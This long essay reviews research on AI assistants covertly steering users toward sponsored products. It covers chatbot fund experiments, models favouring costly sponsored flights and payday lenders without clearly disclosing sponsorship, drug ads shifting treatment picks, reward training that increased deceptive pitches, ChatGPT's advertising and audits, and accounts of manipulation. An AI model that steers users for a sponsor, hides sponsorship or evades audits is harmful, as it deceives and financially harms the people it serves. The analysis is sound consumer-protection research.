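The ordinary chatbot raised the share of correct choices by almost 24 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and cut it by 29 points when it promoted the worse one. When promoting the worse fund, it changed the decisions of at least 46% of the people who would otherwise have chosen correctly. Paid participants influenced investors less in both directions. The financial advisers' influence was closer to that of the chatbots, and when both promoted the worse fund, the difference could easily be due to chance.

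Being good at the task gave little protection. Among investors who invested at least 67 units, 87.7% chose correctly without advice, but fewer than half did after a chatbot had promoted the worse fund. Some of them may not have understood the problem well, because picking the lower percentage fee happened to give the right answer.

Investors had some sense of the chatbot's effect on them. They rated its influence at 3.39 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.83 for a paid participant's. They were also slightly less satisfied with the ordinary chatbot when it had promoted the worse fund (3.75 against 4.08). But Greubel and colleagues didn't ask about suspicion, so it's unclear how many investors realised that the chatbot was steering them.

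### What the bank's disclosure left out

Telling investors about the bank's interest seems to have helped very little. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, correct choices were 0.8 points higher with the disclosure than without it. The margin of error runs from about 7 points lower to 9 points higher, so a modest benefit is possible. Greubel and colleagues also ran the two versions on different days instead of randomly assigning people.

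The bank's version changed two things at once. Investors may have thought a bank's chatbot was more expert but, because of the bonus, less trustworthy. If so, the two effects could have cancelled out, and the disclosure might have worked better for an unknown company.

The disclosure was also vague. Investors learned that the bank's bonus depended on their choice, but not how large it was or which fund earned it. They could guess that the bank's chatbot would recommend the fund that paid the bank, but they couldn't tell whether that fund was the worse one. The same disclosure would have been true of a bank that promoted a fund only when it was better for the customer, and customers should always follow that bank's recommendation. In this experiment, a random draw picked the fund, so the recommendation alone deserved no weight.

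Investors with the bank's chatbot chose correctly 90.0% of the time in one case and 35.2% in the other, which averages 62.6%. Investors with no advice chose correctly about as often, 63.7% of the time. Like the buyers in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, investors with the chatbot would have done just as well on average without it.

A sharper test would tell some investors that the chatbot promotes the worse fund half the time. If correct choices then returned to about 64% whichever fund the chatbot promoted, the problem with the original disclosure was that it left out this information. If the chatbot still swayed investors, they must have trouble ignoring advice even when they know it is worthless.

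### Human advisers who disclose a conflict

Research on human advisers gives some reason to expect that trouble. In the best-known experiment, from Cain, Loewenstein and Moore's *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), some students guessed how much money was in jars of coins, and others, who had a better look at the jars, advised them. A news report, *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy*, says there were 146 students and six jars. The guessers earned more for being accurate. According to Decision Science News' *Honesty, No longer the best policy?*, some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate and others when it was high. In some cases, the guesser learned that the adviser wanted a high guess.

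Guessers who knew about the conflict of interest still didn't discount the advice enough. The disclosure also made the advice more biased. According to Cain and colleagues, advisers raised their figures because they expected guessers to mark them down, and they felt freer to exaggerate because the guessers had been warned.

This can leave people worse off, as an invented example shows. Suppose a jar holds $15. Without disclosure, the adviser says $18 and the guesser takes off $1, so the guess is $2 too high. With disclosure, the guesser is more sceptical and takes off $3, but the adviser says $22, so the guess is $4 too high.

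The same researchers examined both reasons in a follow-up, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). Only compensating for lost sales carries over easily to AI agents. A chatbot doesn't need to feel that exaggeration is fair before it exaggerates, although the people who write its instructions might. In the book-shopping experiment, the models used nearly the same tactics with and without a label, but nobody was adjusting their instructions to win back sales. A company whose sales fell after it introduced a label could tell its assistant to push customers harder.

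Cain's doctoral dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, explains why people discount conflicted advice too little. To correct for a conflict of interest, they have to estimate how much it has distorted the advice, which requires knowing how much the money tempts the adviser and how much she cares about professional standards. Much of the bias is unintentional, but most people picture a corrupt adviser who lies on purpose, so they may conclude that an obviously sincere adviser's advice needs no correction.

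People also tend to trust their own advisers. Cain cites research in which many patients accepted that conflicts of interest affect doctors in general, but few could imagine them affecting their own doctor. Disclosure can increase trust, because a doctor who mentions that a drug company funds her research may seem open, or especially knowledgeable about the drug. An AI assistant that mentions its commission could make a similar impression.

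People may find it hard to ignore advice even when they know it is worthless. In one experiment that Cain describes, people added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number and treated the result as a year. They then said whether Attila the Hun's defeat in Europe came before or after that year, and guessed the actual date. Their guesses were strongly biased towards that year, even though it obviously had nothing to do with Attila. An assistant's warm description of a laptop is far more relevant than a phone number, so it should be even harder to ignore.

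In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain report six experiments showing that disclosure can lower people's trust in advice and still increase the pressure to follow it, because they feel obliged to help the adviser. This pressure should be weaker when the adviser is software, but it might not disappear. People can feel sorry for a small shop that depends on its commissions, and investors in the fund experiment knew that a real participant stood to gain.

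Disclosure has not failed in every experiment. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, discuss studies in which feedback, sanctions or professional norms reduced the harm. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. This is a fair objection to applying those studies to doctors, whose bias is often unconscious. The objection is weaker for an assistant with a hidden instruction to promote one product, because someone did decide to steer the user. But the user would need to know about the instruction, and a notice that the company "may earn a commission" doesn't reveal it.

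Competition between advisers is another possible safeguard. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, also used coin jars, but their advisers had reputations to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make a conflict worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. That depends on whether clients can tell good advice from bad, which is much easier when the advice is about a jar of coins than when it is about a laptop.

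### Whether people learn from experience

Using AI regularly doesn't seem to be enough to make people resist steering. About four in five investors in Greubel and colleagues' chatbot groups used generative AI at least a few times a week, and the chatbots still influenced them strongly. A user might learn more from using one assistant repeatedly, since she could find out how good its advice is.

*Persuasion at First Sight?* (Ischen, Araujo and colleagues, 2024) followed 242 people in the Netherlands who received a daily recipe from a text-based assistant over 15 weekdays. On days 5, 10 and 15, the assistant also recommended a little-known brand of lemonade to go with the meal. Each time, participants rated their trust in the assistant, including whether it put their interests first and gave unbiased recommendations.

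Trust hardly changed over three weeks of recipes and lemonade recommendations, averaging 4.76 out of 7 on day 5, 4.74 on day 10 and 4.81 on day 15. Opinions of the brand improved from 4.55 to 4.91 over the same period. No comparison group got recipes without lemonade, so it's unclear whether the recommendations caused this or people just became familiar with the name.

One result suggested that trust affected persuasion. People who trusted the assistant more than usual on day 10 tended to like the brand more than usual on day 15. Ischen and colleagues found no such link between days 5 and 10, and none with people's intention to buy the lemonade. One positive result among several tests is fairly weak evidence. The study also provides little evidence about the effect of using the assistant more often, since participants had a financial incentive to use it nearly every day and almost all of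 them did.

People learned to resist bad advice in a different experiment, where it was easier to spot. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 888 people take a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Most of them discussed every question with a partner, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. For each question, the partner was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. The quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and the human partners earned money for persuading them.

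Claude persuaded quiz takers of the wrong answer 45.7% of the time, compared with 35.4% for human partners. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the answers right, compared with 55.1% when Claude argued for the wrong answer and 62.4% when a human did. Everyone had heard beforehand that the partner might be a person or an AI and "may or may not be helpful", but this general warning didn't prevent people from being misled.

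Claude's lead over the human partners began at about 13 percentage points and shrank by roughly one point with each quiz question, which would leave about 4 points by the tenth. DeepSeek v3, which Liu and colleagues tested in a second study, also became less persuasive, while the human partners stayed about as persuasive as at the start.

The decline came mainly when Claude was wrong. The rate at which people followed its wrong arguments fell by 1.6 percentage points with each question. For its correct arguments, the rate fell by only 0.5 points, which could be chance. So people may have become better at telling good advice from bad, rather than losing trust in Claude overall. But they accepted nearly 90% of its correct arguments, often because they would have given that answer anyway, so an overall loss of trust would show up less on those questions.

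Catching Claude in an error seems to have made people less likely to follow it. After people remained at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they went along with Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. There was no comparable fall with human partners. Claude used words such as "completely" and "definitely" more often than people did, and this confidence may have made it less persuasive later. Liu and colleagues cite earlier findings that confident advisers seem more credible until others discover that they were wrong.

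The quiz gave people unusually good chances to learn, because the partner misled them on about half the questions and they already knew many of the answers. The laptop shopper knows less about laptops, and her assistant may steer only a few of its recommendations. Her situation is probably closer to the earlier calculation, in which a shopper needed about 160 purchases to identify a steering assistant, than to the ten-question quiz.

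Neither experiment let people build up trust and then exploited it. Ischen and colleagues' assistant was useful for three weeks but never tried to talk anyone into a bad choice. Liu and colleagues' models misled people from the start, before people had built up much trust in them. If an assistant behaved like the enemy in Sobel's model, its user's experience before the betrayal would lead them to trust it.

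### Software that detects a sales pitch

Software might detect steering that users miss. Deol, Contro and Brandão (2025), in *Is this Chatbot Trying to Sell Something?*, tested this on 630 conversations written by a language model. In a third of them the user asked for a product recommendation, in a third the chatbot brought up a product unprompted, and in the rest it recommended nothing. The products ranged from toys to hearing aids. About a third of the conversations used one of eleven sales tactics, such as flattery or pressure. Two people checked that each conversation belonged in its category.

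GPT-4 sorted the conversations correctly 86.4% of the time after seeing one example of each kind, but only 65.4% of the time without examples. Random guessing would have been right about 33% of the time. A much smaller program, which Deol and colleagues trained for the task, reached 78.6%. It takes up about 400 megabytes, so it could run on the user's own device without sending her conversations to another company.

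Newer models would probably score higher, but even a perfect score wouldn't help the laptop shopper. The software classifies answers by who raised the subject, not by whether anyone paid. She asked for a recommendation, so it would correctly classify the assistant's answer as requested. It could also flag a chatbot that suggests sunscreen before a beach holiday, even if the chatbot has no sponsor.

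False alarms could also be common. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a detector catches 86% of covert sales pitches and wrongly flags 14% of other conversations. If 5% of conversations contain a covert pitch, the share of its alarms that are correct is

0.05 × 0.86 / (0.05 × 0.86 + 0.95 × 0.14) ≈ 0.24

About three in four alarms would be false, so users might soon learn to ignore them. Deol and colleagues also mention that companies could use this kind of research to train chatbots to avoid detection, though they think their own dataset is too small for that.

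The software was tested on conversations, not on users, so it's unknown whether its warnings would change what anyone buys. In the compromised-agent experiment, an alert that interrupted the task worked much better than a general disclaimer, but three-quarters of people still missed the problem. A warning that quoted the suspicious sentence might work better than one that only told people to be careful.

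A second assistant could be more useful than a detector, at least when there is a right answer. Before their experiment, Greubel and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini to identify the better fund for 1,000 investment amounts, with no instruction to promote either fund. It was right 99% of the time, so an investor could have discovered the bad advice by asking another copy of the same model without the instruction to promote a fund. This works less well for laptops, because two assistants with no instruction to promote a product may reasonably disagree, and it doesn't work at all if the same manufacturer sponsors both.

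### How far disclosure can help

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, in *The Limits of Transparency*, find disclosure in virtually all policies meant to deal with conflicts of interest. One reason may be that it burdens advisers so little. Cain's dissertation quotes the journalist James Surowiecki, who wrote that full disclosure became popular on Wall Street because "it requires no substantive change".

The experiments with AI agents don't prove that disclosure is useless, because the effects of the "Sponsored" label and the bank's disclosure were both too uncertain to rule out a worthwhile benefit. Neither included guidance on how much to discount the advice. Telling people that a seller is a machine cut sales sharply in one field experiment, but it doesn't help them judge how much to discount the advice either, because it leaves out who profits.

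The better argument for labels is that they let people work out how much to discount paid recommendations. As the earlier calculation showed, a shopper can detect steering by an assistant far sooner if she knows which recommendations to check. A "Sponsored" label on each paid recommendation identifies them, but a general notice that the company earns commissions does not. Most shoppers won't keep count, but a consumer organisation could collect labelled recommendations from many users and publish how often the products turned out to be suitable.

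That would give the shopper a number instead of a vague reason for suspicion. It would still work only if the operator labelled honestly and someone could judge whether each product was suitable. Don Moore, one of the researchers behind the coin-jar experiment, drew the more radical conclusion from it that conflicts of interest were themselves the real problem, and that people should look more at eliminating them than at disclosing them. If an assistant's operator earns the same whatever the shopper buys, she doesn't have to allow for the effect of a commission on its advice.

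## What audits and surveys show about assistants in use

In most of the experiments so far, researchers instructed an agent to steer people. The results show what an agent can do for an operator who wants to steer users, but not whether the assistants people use every day steer them. Some tests fall between instructed steering and everyday use. In these, the operator only names its sponsors, the model happens to see an advertisement, or its training rewards sales.

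### When an operator names its sponsors

For *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 language models play the assistant on a flight-booking website. The system prompt, a set of operator instructions that customers don't see, named three sponsoring airlines. One version asked the model to prioritise displaying their flights, another asked it to guide customers towards them, and a third stated that company guidelines recommended favouring them. None included an instruction to deceive anyone or hide the sponsorship.

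A customer then asked for a flight to Mumbai, and the model could choose between two with similar schedules. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500, and the other cost $500 to $699. Unless the customer cared about the airline, the sponsored flight offered almost no advantage for its higher price. A large majority of the models favoured it anyway, and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time.

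The models also had information about the customer, such as whether he was a neurosurgeon or worked in fast food. They were generally more likely to recommend the expensive flight to customers who seemed well off. With poorer customers, only 8 of the 23 models recommended it more than half the time, and Gemini 3 Pro never did.

In another version, the system prompt gave the website's commission as 1%, 10% or 20%. Sobel's enemy is more tempted to lie when there is more to gain, but most of these models responded only weakly to the size of the commission. They responded more to how much the price would matter to someone with the customer's savings. They seem to have been following an instruction to favour sponsors rather than calculating the operator's profit, so a tiny commission might produce nearly as much steering as a large one.

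The set-up probably inflated some of these rates. In many trials the model had to name one flight and nothing else, so it couldn't mention the cheaper ticket or the sponsorship. A human travel agent given the same instructions might well have recommended the sponsored flight too.

In a further experiment, the models wrote full replies to a customer who asked to book a particular flight that wasn't sponsored. GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative about 94% of the time when it reasoned first and 82% when it didn't. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight in any model's replies. But when the models mentioned the sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship clearly 65% of the time on average.

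The last two tests instructed an assistant to promote its sponsors when it believed this was necessary for the user's benefit. In one, the user wanted help with a maths problem that the assistant could easily solve, and the sponsors were study services. In the other, the user was short of money for something like rent or insulin, and the sponsors were payday lenders, which make very expensive short-term loans.

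| What the model did | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Described the sponsored flight more favourably | 95% | 31% | 19% | 0% |
| Did not clearly disclose the sponsorship | 37% | 83% | 70% | 100% |
| Recommended a study service as well as solving the problem | 47% | 0% | 39% | 25% |
| Suggested a payday lender | 60% or more | 60% or more | 60% or more | 0–1% |

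The two rows about flights average the results for richer and poorer customers when the models reasoned first, and they count only replies that mentioned the sponsored flight. No model did best on every measure. Claude Opus 4.5 never talked up the sponsored flight but also never disclosed the sponsorship, so a customer would have seen the suggestion without learning who benefited from it. Newer models have replaced all four, so the exact rates now matter less than how much the models differed.

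When Wu and colleagues instructed models to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it more, often over 90% of the time. An operator who adds this instruction would have to test whether it works.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated these experiments with 12 models, ten of which anyone can download. Those ten recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average. GPT-4o did so 45% of the time, down from about 71% in the original study, perhaps because OpenAI had since changed the model.

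Their early attempts also show how easily classification errors can distort such figures. Both teams used another language model to classify the replies. In one case, the classifier ran out of space before it could answer, and the rate of sponsored recommendations came out at 4.7%. In another, it mistook the word "sponsoring" in the model's private reasoning for disclosure to the customer, so the models appeared to conceal sponsorship only 3% of the time.

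In Maier and colleagues' version of the payday-loan test, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 promoted a lender in all 200 trials. However, the program that counted promotions searched for phrases such as "payday loan", so it would also have counted a warning against payday loans. The researchers read 30 replies and estimated this error at below 2%, but 30 replies are too few to establish such a low figure.

They also found an easy defence. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% for the ten downloadable models, and from 53% to zero for the two OpenAI models. A table makes it hard to justify paying an extra $700 for much the same flight. The laptop shopper would have to think of asking for one, and it would help her less if the sponsor's laptop costs the same as its rivals, because the assistant chooses which features to compare.

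### When the model only sees an advertisement

A model can favour a sponsor without being told to. In November 2026, Mahmud Omar, Girish Nadkarni and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York published a study of drug advertising in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Shryock (2026) reports in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* that the researchers gave 12 AI models 33 physician-written clinical cases. Each model saw every case both alone and with a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement just before it.

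Across 258,559 responses, the models chose the advertised drug 35% of the time without the advertisement and 47.6% of the time with it. As a share of the responses that had room to change, that is

(47.6 − 35) / (100 − 35) ≈ 0.19

So the advertisement changed at least about one in five of the responses that would otherwise have picked another treatment. But the effect may have been very uneven. In four cases, models went from never choosing the advertised drug to always choosing it. If all 12 models did this, those four cases would account for about 12 of the 12.6 points, and the advertisements would have made almost no difference in the other 29 cases.

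The models often switched between treatments that were all clinically appropriate, and the advertisements didn't clearly increase recommendations for unsupported supplements or plainly worse drugs. This is reassuring about safety, but it also means that a patient who looked up the recommended drug would find nothing wrong with it. In a subset of free-text answers that Omar and colleagues examined, only 29.9% mentioned the advertisement, though a larger share repeated its claims.

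The researchers didn't test whether patients or doctors followed the advice. Many people might, since Fortune (2026) cites an OpenAI survey in which three in five Americans said they had recently used AI tools for health or healthcare questions.

Whether the same thing happens in a real assistant depends on whether the model writing the answer can see the advertisement. An operator can hide advertisements on its own pages from the model, but this is harder when an agent fetches information from elsewhere. *Ads for Agents* (2026) measures servers that give AI agents both tools and advertisements. These advertisements could influence an agent without appearing on the user's screen.

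### When training rewards sales

An operator could also steer users by accident. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had language models write sales pitches for simulated customers, then trained the models on the customers' reactions to win more sales. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing rose by 14%, even though the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful.

The training rewarded whatever persuaded customers. If a pitch that exaggerates a laptop's battery life wins more sales than an accurate one, the model learns to exaggerate, even if nobody wants this or knows about it. Fogg argued that a persuasive computer's intent comes from the people who make it or use it. Here the developers would have intended only to sell more, with deception as a side effect.

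Simulated customers are easier to fool than real ones in at least one respect, because they never receive the product and so can't complain, return it or shop elsewhere next time. A company that trained its assistant on sales minus refunds would discourage some of these lies, but not steering buyers toward one of two working laptops, since they would have no reason to return either. Rewarding clicks on advertisements or time spent in conversation could cause similar problems, although El and Zou's sales result doesn't show how large they would be.

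This kind of steering also leaves no hidden instruction to find, so someone who obtained the system prompt might read only that the assistant should be honest and helpful.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

The most widely discussed advertising in an assistant is in ChatGPT. OpenAI announced it on 16 January 2026 and began testing it in the United States on 9 February, for logged-in adults on the free version or the cheap Go subscription. By October the ads had reached 89 countries, and OpenAI had reported revenue equivalent to $1 billion a year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026).

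The ads appear below the answer. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that they are labeled "sponsored", stay visually separate from the answer and do not influence it. Advertisers don't see users' conversations. OpenAI chooses the ads based on the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and responses to earlier ads. In the original test, it excluded users it believed to be under 18 and kept ads away from sensitive subjects such as health and politics. The restriction on sensitive subjects, if it works, would keep drug ads away from the kinds of questions that Omar and colleagues tested.

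OpenAI has since described how ChatGPT's advertising system works (Osmundson, 2026, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*). A custom language model interprets what the user wants over several turns, and the system runs an auction among advertisers. This runs separately from the system that writes the reply, so a fault in the advertising doesn't delay the answer. By this account, the ads are chosen based on the conversation but don't affect what the assistant says.

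The Reuters Institute's *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots* places possible ad formats on a range from obvious to hidden, and puts OpenAI's at the obvious end. An outside audit by Lurie, Encarnación, Friedler and Metaxa supports this. They created 91 simulated accounts, held more than 127,000 conversations with ChatGPT and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that the ads were clearly separate from the answers, and that most promoted a company rather than a specific product.

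Three of the researchers also discuss who sees the advertisements in an article for the Brookings Institution, *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026). In the audit, accounts with a lower simulated income were more likely to get them. Each extra $1,000 of median household income multiplied the odds by 0.98. That sounds small, but over a difference of $50,000 it comes to

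0.98<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.36

so the richer account would have only a little over a third of the odds. The audit can't explain why. OpenAI or its advertisers might favour poorer users, or the simulated accounts might have talked about different things. The audit found no significant relationship with race, but it was too small to rule one out.

The audit collected advertisements but didn't test the promise that matters most to the laptop shopper, which is that the answers don't favour advertisers. Adblock Plus (2026), whose owner makes ad-blocking software, provides some weak evidence. Its testers found that ChatGPT sometimes recommended a competitor of the brand advertised under its answer. This suggests that ChatGPT doesn't always favour its advertisers, but it could still favour them slightly.

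In September 2026, OpenAI also began testing Sponsored Agents, which it describes in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A user who clicks on an advertisement can start a conversation with an agent sponsored by the business. Even if OpenAI keeps its promise that ChatGPT's own answers will stay independent, that doesn't make the sponsor's agent a neutral adviser. Because the user chose to click on an advertisement, she has more warning than the participants in the book-shopping experiment. But she is still in the app she trusts for other advice, and after several turns she may not be thinking about whose agent it is. An experiment could test this by asking users halfway through the conversation whose agent they are talking to.

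### Other assistants

Perplexity began experimenting with advertisements in 2024, before ChatGPT carried any, and Microsoft's Copilot followed a few months later, according to Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026). The article also lists Google's AI Mode and Amazon's Rufus as assistants that carry advertisements. The search-marketing company SE Ranking tried more than 50,000 commercial prompts in ChatGPT and found advertisements on 25.94% of them, compared with 29.45% in its earlier research on AI Mode, Search Engine Land reports.

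The advertising formats differ in ways that affect what users notice. In ChatGPT, Adblock Plus found a plain labelled box. Copilot first wrote a sentence connecting the user's question to the advertisement, then put the labelled box underneath. Copilot's label is just as visible, but the assistant's own words introduce the advertisement, and a user might read them as a recommendation.

Some of OpenAI's largest competitors have used the absence of ads as a selling point, running Super Bowl commercials that presented advertising as a threat to the integrity of chatbots (Snyder, *Advertising in AI Chatbots*). According to Search Engine Land, neither Google's Gemini app nor Anthropic's Claude showed ads in March 2026, though Google had not ruled them out.

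A company that shows no ads may still have commercial interests, such as promoting its own products or pleasing a business partner. It may also supply its model to another company's shop. Wu and colleagues' experiments are most relevant to this last case, because the shop writes the system prompt and the model's developer may never see a sponsor's name.

### What users expect

Surveys give only a rough idea of whether people think assistants are commercially neutral. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* reports on a survey of the consultancy's consumer panel in February 2026, soon after the first advertisements appeared. Most respondents would tolerate advertisements in exchange for free access, but they were generally sensitive to anything that blurred the line between helpful information and paid promotion. The panel's volunteers may not represent users in general,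 and people who object to a blurred line may not notice one.

OpenAI reported in March that advertising had not affected its measures of consumer trust, and that few users dismissed the advertisements. One would expect this if the answers are independent of the advertising and users can see that, but trust would also stay the same if an assistant steered people without their noticing. In the book-shopping experiment, people were just as satisfied with their choices when the chatbot had steered them.

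In January, before the test began, speculation was already widespread among ChatGPT users who believed they had seen paid placements in its answers. They may have been reacting to ordinary mentions of a brand, much as one in ten participants reported bias in the neutral book-shopping chat. Other users could miss real steering, and a change in overall trust would not reveal either kind of mistake.

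A more useful survey would show a representative sample of users an ordinary product recommendation, with no advertisement beside it, and ask who they think could have paid for it. It would also need to ask whether they would check the recommendation before buying, because someone who says she distrusts AI companies may still buy whatever the assistant lists first.

### Whether anyone has caught a major assistant

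None of these audits documents a major assistant secretly favouring a paying sponsor in its answers. The closest thing to an accusation is *ChatGPT Changed Their Algorithm 46 Days Before Announcing Ads*, by the marketing agency Seer Interactive. It reports that the way ChatGPT mentioned the agency's clients' brands began to change on 1 December 2025, and calls this a "smoking gun".

The timing is weak evidence of steering. OpenAI could have updated the model or changed how it searches the web, and December is an unusual month for shopping. The change also came before OpenAI began testing advertisements. To show steering, Seer would need to find that brands gained more after they started paying than similar brands that didn't pay.

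Finding such a shift would not be very expensive. Suppose ChatGPT recommends a laptop brand in 20% of relevant answers, and this rises to 23% once the brand starts advertising. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual standard of statistical significance, an auditor would need about

7.84 × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.23 × 0.77) / 0.03² ≈ 2,900

answers from before and the same number from after. That makes about 5,800 in all, and Lurie and colleagues held more than twenty times as many conversations. Unlike a calculation based on pooled purchase records, this doesn't require anyone to find out whether the laptops were suitable.

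It is much harder to find out why the recommendations changed. The brand may have started advertising because it had just released a better laptop, which would earn it more recommendations anyway. Researchers could compare free accounts with the more expensive subscriptions, which have no advertisements, but the two may use different models. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* points out that users can't inspect a model's training to see whether someone has adjusted it to favour a product.

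Asking an assistant whether a recommendation was paid for is not a reliable way to find out. AdExchanger reports a case in which ChatGPT gave a wrong answer about where its advertisements were, and OpenAI confirmed the error. If the model that writes the answers works separately from the advertising system, it may have no information about payments. Its denial that anyone paid for a recommendation would then be sincere, in so far as a model can be, but very weak evidence.

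Simulated accounts lack the years of past chats that a real user may have and that OpenAI's advertising system can use. An assistant that steered only users with a long history, or only those who seldom checked its advice, could pass an audit that used new accounts. An assistant could also steer users before it recommends anything. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* examines agents that influence a choice through the questions they ask. If an assistant asks the laptop shopper about screen quality, where the sponsor does well, but never about battery life, its recommendation may follow reasonably from her answers.

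An auditor could check the system prompt to see whether the operator had told the assistant to favour anyone, and the logs to see what real users read and which of them went on to buy. Neither would be enough if the steering came from training, as in El and Zou's experiment. The operator could run a better test by randomly removing some advertisers from the system for a while and checking whether the assistant still recommended them as often. This would detect any influence that passed through the advertising system, but not a preference that training had built into the model. Outsiders would still have to trust the operator to publish an unwelcome result.

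## What would make undetected steering wrong

Even if an auditor proved that an assistant favoured its sponsors, the operator could deny wronging anyone, because the laptop the assistant recommended was good and everything it said about the laptop was true. People who disagree tend to call such steering manipulation, but philosophers dispute what manipulation is, and the same conduct counts as manipulation under some accounts but not others.

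### Three accounts of manipulation

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions. Manipulators usually exploit weaknesses in how people decide, such as the weight they give to irrelevant facts, and are more effective when they know the weaknesses of the particular person they are targeting. Neither is required for influence to count as manipulation, but the influence must be hidden. A shopper who knows that someone is trying to influence her can take that into account when she decides. If she doesn't know, she acts on someone else's reasons while thinking the decision is her own.

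An influence in plain view can still be hidden in this sense. Most people can guess why cigarette packets carry gruesome pictures. But Susser and colleagues think the public would rightly feel manipulated if it turned out that the alcohol industry had paid officials to put the pictures there to get people to drink instead of smoke. The laptop shopper is in much the same position, since she can see the recommendation but not the payment behind it.

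*(Online) manipulation* (Klenk, 2021) argues that manipulation is sometimes hidden but always careless. On this account, a manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and picks a method without regard to whether it will reveal to that person any reasons for doing so. For example, a meditation app might send reminders because they show users a reason to meditate. But if its designers would have sent them even if they gave no such reason, just to keep people using the app, the reminders are manipulative. A manipulator who is careless in this sense may still plan meticulously. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk now uses "indifference" instead, because "carelessness" made people think of laziness.

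Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares manipulation to moving someone's psychological levers of belief, desire and emotion away from their ideal settings. Ideally, people attend to beliefs that are true and relevant, want most what they think they have most reason to do, and feel emotions that fit the situation. Manipulation depends on the influencer's own view of these ideals, just as lying depends on what the liar believes. An advertiser who believes a silly claim therefore doesn't manipulate anyone by repeating it, though repeating it may be wrong for some other reason.

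An open guilt trip shows how much these accounts differ. In an example that Klenk takes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a holiday in New York, which her father Mike thinks is too dangerous. He keeps telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) notes that people commonly count guilt trips as manipulation, although they are hard to miss. Susser and colleagues disagree. They would say that Mike coerced Janice if she couldn't resist, and that she simply gave in to a bad reason if she could.

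Klenk does count Mike's use of guilt as manipulation. But Mike might say he was telling Janice about his worry, which is a reason for her to stay at home, so Klenk's verdict depends on whether he would have used guilt anyway. On Noggle's account, Mike is not a manipulator, because in Barnhill's story he thinks Janice ought to feel extremely guilty. He would be one if he privately thought that so much guilt was excessive.

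Now suppose an operator takes no commission and covertly nudges the shopper towards the laptop that is best for her. In a similar case from Susser and colleagues, a man plans an evening of martinis that he agrees he shouldn't drink. His friends post articles about the calories in alcohol, knowing he will see them, and he decides not to drink. Susser and colleagues think his friends have manipulated him, even though he made a better decision.

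For Klenk, whether steering is manipulation depends on the method. An assistant that points out a laptop's low weight because the shopper asked for a light one is showing her a reason to buy it. If the operator lists the same laptop first because people tend to buy whatever comes first, Klenk counts that as manipulation, even if the laptop is the best one. Noggle would call this nudge a kind of counselling, unless the assistant misled her, for instance by falsely claiming that only two were left in stock.

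| Account | Open guilt trip | Covert nudge towards the best laptop | Covert steering for a commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susser and colleagues | Not manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| Klenk | Manipulation, if Mike doesn't care whether guilt shows her a reason | Manipulation only if the operator doesn't care whether the nudge shows her a reason | Manipulation, if the operator would use the same pitch whatever her reasons |
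| Noggle | Manipulation only if Mike thinks the guilt is excessive | Not manipulation, unless it misleads her | Manipulation only if the operator means to mislead her about the laptop's merits |

The last column shows a weakness in Noggle's account. Most operators will have no opinion about which laptop suits a particular shopper, so they can hardly intend to lead her away from it. Klenk's account covers these operators because it requires only indifference. Noggle's account works better for the book-shopping experiment, where the researchers knew that the sponsored books were no better than the others and still told the models to push them.

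Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to be hidden, it stops being manipulation as soon as the target spots it. A car salesman who appeals to a buyer's pride would then have manipulated her only if she failed to notice. Klenk worries that this view encourages governments to educate the public instead of restraining manipulators. Susser and colleagues can answer much of this objection because they recommend judging a practice by whether someone tried to hide an influence, even if some targets noticed it.

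Susser and colleagues tend to assume that knowing about an influence gives people control over it, so they have more trouble accounting for people who see through an influence and still give in to it. One of Klenk's examples is an online marketer who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows why she is seeing them, but she begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Research on conflicts of interest also suggests that people often can't discount advice enough even when they know it is biased.

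### Where the wrong might lie

Klenk's definition doesn't settle whether the operator did anything wrong. Under it, a great many sales are manipulative, because sellers rarely aim to reveal a buyer's reasons. But Klenk doesn't conclude that all these sales are objectionable. Parents often have to manipulate young children, and Klenk suspects that this is usually permissible.

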